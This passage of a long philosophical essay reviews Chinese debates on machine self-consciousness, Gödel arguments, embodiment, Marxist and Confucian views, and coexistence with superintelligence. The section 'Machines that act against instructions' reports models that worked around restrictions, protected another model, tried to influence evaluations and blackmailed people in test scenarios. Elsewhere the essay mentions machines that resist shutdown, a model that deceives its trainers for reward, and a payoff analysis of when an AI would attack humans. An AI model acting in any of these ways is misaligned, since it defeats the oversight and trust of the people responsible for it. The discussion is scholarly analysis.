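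That leaves 2-1 and 3-1, which tie at 5. Action 3-1 achieves more than 2-1 but damages the hardware, which 2-1 does not. If Azhi's training leads it to take 2 and then 2-1, Qin concludes that it has developed an awareness of its own value, at least functionally. If ordinary people would choose the same, Azhi passes the test. He adds that the two steps are only an illustration and that a real test might need three or more.

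### What a pass would show

The numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. Over both steps, the route through action 2 has a goal value of 11 and a self-value of −1, while the route through action 3 has 13 and −3, so both total 10. A programmer could therefore make Azhi pass by adding one line of code that makes it take the less damaging route when the totals tie. A laptop that switches itself off when it overheats also protects itself, but it is not generally considered self-conscious.

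The result also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose Azhi counts damage to itself at 1.1 times the listed value and considers one step at a time. Action 3 then scores 5 and action 2 scores 4.9, so Azhi takes action 3, has only 3-1 left, and fails. If it counts damage at 0.9 times the listed value, action 2 scores 5.1 and Azhi passes. A short-sighted robot therefore does better on this test if it gives less weight to damage to itself. Adding more steps to the test wouldn't help, because ordinary planning software can add up values over any number of steps.

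Qin would answer that Azhi's concern for itself emerges in training rather than being given in advance. In his set-up, however, the designers supply the scale of self-value and rank program, body and arms on it. Azhi learns only how to trade one scale against the other. Even if it had worked out both scales alone, that would not be enough for self-consciousness, because bacteria evolved to swim away from poisons without any designer and hardly anyone calls them self-conscious.

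A being that is plainly self-conscious could also fail the test. A human forester who walks into a fire to save a teammate, knowing that she will probably die, takes action 1. If she would do so every time, then under Qin's rule she has no self-consciousness, even though she may fully understand what she is giving up.

A more basic problem is that the test does not measure what Zhao defined. Azhi compares outcomes, including damage to itself, but it never has to judge whether its values are right. A closer test would ask Azhi why damaged hardware deserves a three-point deduction, and whether it could find and correct a fault in its own ranking. But a language model can produce plausible answers to such questions, and the judges would again have to decide whether to believe them. Their verdict may depend on who they are. In *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness"), Lin Zuoquan (2025), of Peking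 University, mentions surveys in which the public generally thought chatbots were conscious and experts generally thought they were not.

Qin agrees with Kurzweil that robots will truly have minds once they tell us about their feelings and we believe them, but people can believe a machine and be wrong. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma defend machine consciousness on functionalist grounds. Functionalists could accept a test based on what a machine does, but they would still have to choose the right function, and looking after its own hardware doesn't seem to be the right one.

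### Gödel as a guarantee of human superiority

Zhao used Gödel to explain what machines lack, whereas Qin uses him to argue that humans will remain superior in overall ability even to machines that become self-conscious. He says that Gödel's theorem limits AI because AI is a formal system, and that millions of years of evolution have given humans a complexity that no program can fully capture.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known argument of this kind in 1961. Given any machine that does arithmetic, Lucas said, a person can see that its Gödel sentence is true although the machine cannot prove it. The standard answer, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that the person knows only that if the machine's system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To know that the sentence itself is true, the person would have to know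 that the system is consistent, and for a very complicated machine nobody may be able to find that out.

The same question arises about people. Nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent, and people contradict themselves every day. If a formal system could capture all human reasoning, that system would either be inconsistent or have an unprovable Gödel sentence. Qin can avoid this conclusion only by insisting that no formal system could capture human reasoning. That is already his premise about evolution, so Gödel's theorem adds nothing to his argument. Incompleteness also does not put humans above machines, since an incomplete system could still prove far more than any person ever will.

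Qin also argues that a machine combining several formal systems would be weaker in each field than a specialized one, and weaker than a human overall. Evidence from mathematics counts against the first claim. In 2024 Google DeepMind needed two specialized systems to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a year later a version of its general-purpose model Gemini reached gold.

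### Whether a mind needs a body

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, doubts that command of language is enough. In *人工智能可能具有想象力吗？* ("Could artificial intelligence have imagination?"), Xu (2023) takes his standard for imagination from Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945), a Japanese philosopher of the Kyoto School who was deeply influenced by Marxism. Miki thought imagination joined reason to feeling. Xu draws four requirements from Miki's work: a body, a will, practical dealings with the material world, and the power to hold a group together through shared images, as myths do. Xu considers the body the most important.

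Xu compares ChatGPT to Mary, the woman in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who learns the whole theory of colour in a black-and-white room. ChatGPT knows that cars stop at a red light, but it cannot picture the light. Xu also asked it for a scene in which Brutus kills Caesar partly because they love the same woman. In ChatGPT's scene, Brutus announces his jealousy. Xu thinks ChatGPT missed that a statesman would be ashamed of this motive and would talk about anything else. He also thinks more training text would not fix this, because what an embarrassed person says instead depends on the particular conversation.

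Xu thinks adding cameras would not be enough either, because people connect sensation to words through schematic pictures. To use the word "enter", for instance, a speaker needs a picture of an object moving along a path into a container. He believes engineers could build some of these links. The psychologist Irving Biederman analysed visible shapes into at most 36 simple solids, which people can combine to imagine objects they have never seen. He does not extend this to taste and pain, which depend on the workings of a living body. In Xu's view, a robot could follow a recipe but could not imagine a new dish and then taste whether it was good. He concludes that AI will never have all of human imagination and should always count as a tool.

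If Xu is right, a machine could have words for everything and still be unable to think about everything, so it would lack Zhao's first function. But people blind from birth use colour words sensibly and are as self-conscious as anyone, so a missing sense can limit what someone imagines without taking away their mind. Xu's evidence is also dated, since chatbots now take in pictures and sound, and one clumsy scene from an early version shows little about what machines can do in principle. His argument is strongest against a machine with no bodily feeling at all, though it is unclear why such a machine could not examine its own reasoning.

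Xu concedes that engineers could simply write a need for self-preservation into a machine's algorithm. The machine might then have an "emotion" of a kind, because it would concentrate its resources on any threat to its survival. Such a machine could pass Qin's test and still be only a tool in Xu's view. It might also resist its owner's attempts to switch it off.

### Machines that act against instructions

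Zhao claims that humans can control any machine that lacks self-consciousness. Morris's runaway program of 1988 was already evidence against this, and events in 2025 and 2026 are stronger evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

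In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that pursued a motive of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to influence an evaluation. In its earlier tests, models engaged in blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios, and the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail. Nobody has shown that any of these systems is self-conscious.

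A defender of Zhao could reply that humans caused some of these failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude had been connected to the open internet by mistake after its evaluators told it that it was in a simulation without access. Claude believed them and had not decided to break out. The reply is good for those cases but poor for cases where a model met a restriction and went around it. Even where the mistake was human, a company has rather weak control over its models if it has to search 481 million transcripts to find out what they did.

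The defender could also say, correctly so far, that none of this threatened humanity's control over its own future, which is Zhao's real concern. But a more capable system that behaved the same way could do much more harm. That extra harm would come from the system's capacity, which Zhao says is not the source of the danger.

Zhao's warning about human desires is a better defence. A model that protects another model may have picked up something like loyalty from human writing, and Zhao said that machines that learned human motives would be the most dangerous. But on this defence, the learned motives would cause the harm whether or not the machine was conscious of itself.

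Or the defender could argue that a model which tries to influence its own evaluation has begun to treat its own rules as an object of thought. In *人工智能发展如何抉择*, Wei Yidong (2025), a philosopher at Shanxi University, proposes a "quasi-minded" stage (拟心) between machines without minds and machines with them, which allows for such cases. But Zhao expected that scientists would have to build self-consciousness into machines deliberately. If it can instead develop by degrees in systems that companies train for other purposes, then his ban on self-reflective AI needs a threshold, which neither his two functions nor Qin's forester provides.

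## Humanist, Marxist, Confucian and functionalist answers

Zhao wanted to stop AI before it could reflect on itself. Other philosophers thought people could avoid the danger without a ban. Some put their hopes in better humans or a better economic system, and others were ready to give up humanity's special status or share the world with conscious machines.

### Humans who improve themselves

Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, accepts many of Zhao's concerns. In *Humanism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he grants that AI may become a superintelligence, which would put humans at risk of domination, enslavement or even extinction. He also doubts that built-in morals would last, because a machine able to copy itself could also rewrite the code humans imposed on it.

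Han objects that pessimists assume AI will keep getting better while human ability stays where it is, and so conclude that humans are bound to lose. He argues that human evolution has not ended and that people can now direct it. Gene editing can change what children inherit, and a brain-computer link might let people add memory or calculating power and upgrade it later. Han calls people altered in such ways "composite humans" (合成人), and says the first appeared when surgeons began to implant artificial parts.

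He asks those who want to keep human nature as it is to imagine that the earliest modern humans had reasoned the same way. They would have refused cooked food because it would change their bodies and make some of them unusually clever, and refused clothes because people who wore them could live in places where others froze. If they had succeeded, there would now be no civilization to defend. The argument works well against the view that every change to human nature is a loss. It is weaker against Zhao, who objects to gambles that could end the species, a risk that cooking food did not carry.

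Han then infers that human intellect has been rising along with AI, because every advance in AI so far has come from human creativity. If people stopped improving today, he says, AI would remain at today's level for ever and would threaten nobody. This does not follow, because people can build something that outdoes them without getting any better at the task themselves. The makers of AlphaGo Zero, which Han mentions, did not have to become stronger players. Programs can also help to build other programs without people becoming cleverer. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests code, had made a small cut, of about 1 per cent, in the training time of the Gemini models it runs on.

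Speed is also a problem. A child with edited genes needs some twenty years to grow up, whereas AlphaGo Zero took three days to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Implants would be quicker, but much of the added intelligence would be AI, and Han warns that a hidden back door could let someone control or poison a person's brain. He also notes that if people could exchange memories, several might share one identity, and the usual grounds for believing in free will would fail. His remedy could therefore cause some of the loss of control it is meant to prevent.

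Han still thinks optimism is reasonable, partly because he expects artificial rivals to spur human evolution as tools did. They might, but having a rival doesn't ensure survival, since the Neanderthals also had one and died out.

### Who owns the machine

Yuan Wei, who teaches in the School of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, thinks Zhao and Hawking fear the wrong thing (*Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, 2021). He works from historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces its goods shapes its laws, politics and ideas.

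Yuan first argues that AI cannot rule anyone. He holds that people are made human by practice (实践), the purposeful activity through which they change the world and develop themselves. Marx wrote that the worst architect is superior to the best bee because the architect has already built the house in the mind. Yuan argues that AI has no such purpose, since it carries out instructions, has no needs, cannot invent anything and does not know what it is doing. He concludes that it is only "machine 2.0", which replaces some mental labour as earlier machines replaced physical labour.

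He then argues that the benefits and risks of AI come from how it is used, which depends on who owns it and what the society values. Under capitalism, owners use AI to raise profits. Workers lose their jobs, the rich may upgrade their own bodies and their children's genes, and rival states build intelligent weapons that could destroy humanity. Under socialism, the same machines would give everyone more free time. Yuan admits that people in a socialist society might still use AI to attack one another, but he considers such risks small and controllable. He believes that China's system has removed the source of the major risks.

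Part of this is persuasive. A company racing its competitors has a reason to cut short its safety tests, and whether automation brings leisure or poverty does depend largely on who receives the gains. But the claim that AI cannot invent has not lasted. Engineers gave AlphaEvolve a problem they did not know the answer to, and it found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969.

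AI might be able to dominate people even if it never engages in practice. Yuan quotes Marx's description of machinery under capitalism as dead labour that dominates living labour and drains it. Capital has no mind or purpose, yet Marx thought that it ruled workers and that competition forced even capitalists to do things they might not have chosen. Yuan could reply, correctly, that capital is a relation between people, but no one person controls that relation. His own tradition therefore already has a model of how people can be dominated without anyone ruling them.

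Yuan does not consider a system that its owner cannot control. If every risk comes from use, every risk requires a user, but a program that copies itself to other computers or evades an order to stop no longer has one in the relevant sense. Changing the owner would not help. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 belonged to a socialist state and was not run for private profit. It is also unclear whether China passes Yuan's test, since private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek own many of its leading models.

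### The end of human privilege

The Berggruen Institute's meetings of scientists and philosophers, which began in late 2017, led to a book of more than 300 pages. According to the institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, CITIC published it in Chinese in March 2020, with chapters by 17 thinkers versed in Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism and Western philosophy. An English volume followed in 2021. Zhao contributed a chapter that treats endless technological progress as a gamble.

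Li Chenyang, who teaches philosophy in Singapore, argues in the same book that AI means the end of humanity, though not of the human species. Li says people have always wanted to be special in some flattering way and, like Yu Hai in Shanghai, lists the blows to that pride from Copernicus to Freud. High intelligence seemed to be the last thing that made people special, and Li argues that AI is now taking that away.

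The threat from AI differs from the earlier ones because engineers can design machines to have chosen traits. The Confucian philosopher Mencius held that only humans have a heart that cannot bear to see suffering, but a robot can be programmed to stop when it detects suffering. Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought humans stood out because they form communities, but military robots can coordinate too. Li expects engineers will be able to reproduce any other trait people might name.

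This argument moves too quickly. Mencius's example is a person who sees a child about to fall into a well and feels alarm, with no thought of reward or reputation. A robot that stops at a cry of pain has copied the behaviour, but whether it also feels the alarm is still in dispute. Li's better argument is that humans may never have had a special essence to lose. In that case there is less reason to mourn, and Li thinks people should welcome the change.

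"End" can also mean purpose, and Li wants AI to serve human purposes. He thinks people should make advanced machines as ethical as they see fit, with rules of conduct based on the first principle of human benefit. For a nursing robot, he prefers a Mencian design, in which an overriding ban on doing harm serves as the kind heart. For most other machines, he favours Xunzi's approach of training by social rules.

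These two halves are hard to reconcile, because if humans are not special, it is unclear why a machine cleverer than they are should exist mainly for their benefit. Li's Confucianism suggests an answer. Mencius taught graded love, in which people are affectionate to their parents, care about other people and treat things gently. Parents do not have to be better than other people to come first, so humans may put humans first without claiming to be superior. Li uses the same grading to give advanced AI some moral standing without full equality. But a super AI that learned graded love might put other AIs first, for equally good Confucian reasons.

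### Whether China is calmer

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, who edited the book and directs the institute's China Center, draws on the meetings to argue that there has been much less panic about existential risk from AI in China than in the West. Song offers three explanations.

The first is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not set humans above the rest of nature. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a superintelligence might be another kind of higher being. But Song also says that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will exceed human intelligence, and that doubt alone could keep them calm, without Daoism. She adds that respect for nature may require people to guide AI and sometimes suppress it, which is closer to Zhao's position than to calm.

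Her second explanation is ease with change, which she traces to the *Book of Changes*. She quotes its German translator, Richard Wilhelm, who wrote that every situation has a way out. This does not hold for extinction. Zhao and Yu Hai also started from the *Book of Changes* but drew warnings about technology from it, so the book can support either attitude.

Song's third explanation is the tradition of self-cultivation. Many Chinese philosophers think people must first examine themselves, because only ethically responsible people will build a moral machine. This is a good reason to worry about the builders, but it gives little reason to be less worried overall.

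Song writes that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed of all, because robots that care for the old threaten the family bonds on which Confucianism rests. This fear concerns family life rather than extinction, so it does not refute her account, but it shows that Confucianism does not make people calm about AI in general. Zhao is a clearer counterexample, as is Zeng Yi by now, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whose chapter in the book was about a harmonious society of humans and AI. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world paying attention to super AI?"), a conversation with the commentator Peng Fei that looks back on 2025, Zeng warns that even a small gap between a super AI's goals and human values could become catastrophic as its abilities grow.

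Song cites no survey. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. This fits her picture of a more relaxed public, but a question about products is weak evidence of how people view extinction or of what philosophers think. The figure was also above 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and India, where the *Book of Changes* does not explain public attitudes.

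### Coexistence without a game

In 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, Wang and Ma of Xiamen University concluded, oddly, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible but super AI is possible. They use "super AI" roughly as Bostrom uses "superintelligence" and, unlike Zhao, do not include self-consciousness in the definition.

Wang and Ma's case against AGI starts with a thought experiment in which a virus threatens to wipe out humanity, dogs are immune, and surgeons save people by moving their brains into dogs' bodies. The familiar distinction between people and dogs would then no longer hold. They infer that no necessary line separates humans from these hybrids, or human intelligence from a machine built to match it. If nobody can tell the two apart in principle, they argue, the question of whether AGI is possible is meaningless, and AGI cannot be achieved. Super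 AI avoids this problem because it would be plainly different from human intelligence, just as everyone can recognize a bald man although nobody can say how many hairs mark the boundary.

The comparison with baldness works against the argument it is meant to support. A man going bald passes through a stage where it is unclear whether he is bald, and a gradually improving machine would pass through the human level in the same way. A forged banknote still exists even if no expert can distinguish it from a real one.

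Wang and Ma's argument that AI could be conscious is better. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, just as one might define a mousetrap as anything that catches mice, whatever its parts. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to avoidance. If nerve cells can play that role, perhaps a dog's brain or a computer can too, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. This conclusion depends on the functionalist definition. Someone who thinks pain is above all a feeling will reply that a machine could play the whole role and feel nothing. Wang and Ma answer that nobody has given sufficient reason to rule out feeling in a future AI, which is fair but leaves open whether any machine will have it.

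They then describe two possible futures. In a "homo-intelligence society", which they call zero-sum, each new kind of higher intelligence destroys and replaces the old one. In a "hetero-intelligence society", which they call positive-sum, several kinds live together to their mutual benefit. They imagine nine kinds of intelligence, including enhanced humans, intelligent swarms and thinking planets.

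Wang and Ma say that they use evolutionary and game theory to show how coexistence is possible, but they specify no strategies or payoffs. A small game shows what they would need to establish. Suppose that humans and a super AI each choose in every round whether to cooperate or attack. The human gain comes first in each pair:

| | AI cooperates | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
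| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation produces the largest total payoff, 6, but in a single round each side gains more by attacking, whatever the other does. This can change if the game is repeated. Suppose another round follows with probability *p*, and each side responds to an attack by attacking forever. Lasting cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − *p*) to each side, while attacking first is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) to the attacker. Cooperation is at least as good if *p* is one half or more.

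But humans can retaliate only if they survive the first attack. If it destroys them and the AI then gains *v* per round on its own, cooperation is in the AI's interest only if *p* is at least 2/(5 − *v*), and never if *v* is 3 or more. So coexistence depends on whether a superintelligence would be better off with humans than without them. Wang and Ma admit that humans would have no advantage in such a conflict, and they give no reason to think that *v* would be low.

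They propose instead to change what the AI wants by giving it compassion as early as possible. They also want laws, ethics committees like those in medicine, and a global body, and they would drop the demand that AI always obey humans. Drawing on Searle's theory of social facts such as money and office, they argue that once an AI is self-conscious, it could declare its own moral standing as people do. But on Searle's theory, a declaration works only if a community accepts it. Humans would still have to decide whether to recognize the AI, unless it had become strong enough not to need their recognition.

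### Fantasy or break

By 2025 the philosophers disagreed about whether superintelligence should be studied. Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025) describes a forum held that April. There, Liu Yongmou of Renmin University in Beijing called research on superintelligence a "dangerous fantasy". He said that using AGI to solve existing problems would be like putting out a fire with gunpowder, and dismissed AGI as a marketing ploy by technology companies. He wanted limited growth, with AI that people can control.

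The marketing ploy and gunpowder descriptions are compatible, because a company can oversell a technology and still build something dangerous. Liu's limit, like Zhao's ban, would be hard to enforce against firms that profit from ignoring it. At the same forum, Yan Hongxiu, who teaches in a school of Marxism in Shanghai, listed ways that attempts to align AGI could fail, including flawed training and a model that deceives its trainers to earn reward. Yuan's Marxist account had left out such faults in the machine itself.

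Yang Qingfeng, who chaired the forum, insisted that superintelligence was a tangible reality. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) adds two more breaks in AI's development to the first, at which a tool becomes an agent. At the second, the agent becomes a knower in its own right, and at the third, its arrival changes what it is to exist as a human being. Yang prefers to call the third a "leap of existence" rather than use Zhao's "upgrade of existence", which Yang considers too mild because an upgrade suggests continuity.

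The evidence for even the first break is weak. Yang cites RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot system that could pick out an object to use as a makeshift hammer, and takes this as a sign that machines are becoming subjects. Choosing a hammer shows some reasoning, but it does not show that the robot is a subject. Yang does say that the essay is speculative and does not try to prove that superintelligence is possible. Its most troubling idea comes from the Danish philosopher Kierkegaard, who described Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son as a leap of faith. Yang suggests that people may have to trust a superintelligence just as unconditionally, but Abraham believed that God was good, and people may not have the same belief about a superintelligence.

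Yang's later paper, *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026), answers scholars who regard talk of superintelligence as a new rhetoric or a form of entertainment. Yang agrees that the media hype does harm, but thinks that dwelling on it distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

The June 2026 Fudan report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), turned this philosophy into a proposal for "intelligent contracts" between humans and machines. Software would monitor for ethical friction, suspend any conflict and pass it to people for a final decision. Duan Weiwen of CASS and Liu were among the expert advisers, although neither necessarily endorsed every conclusion.

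The main objection comes from the report's own account of contracts, in which Yang and colleagues note that states that join an alliance out of necessity may leave once they are strong enough. They hope to avoid this with a "positive contract" that does not rest on necessity. But a superintelligence would be the strongest party of all, and its makers would need some reason to expect it to stay. Giving humans the final decision would solve this problem only if the superintelligence obeyed them.
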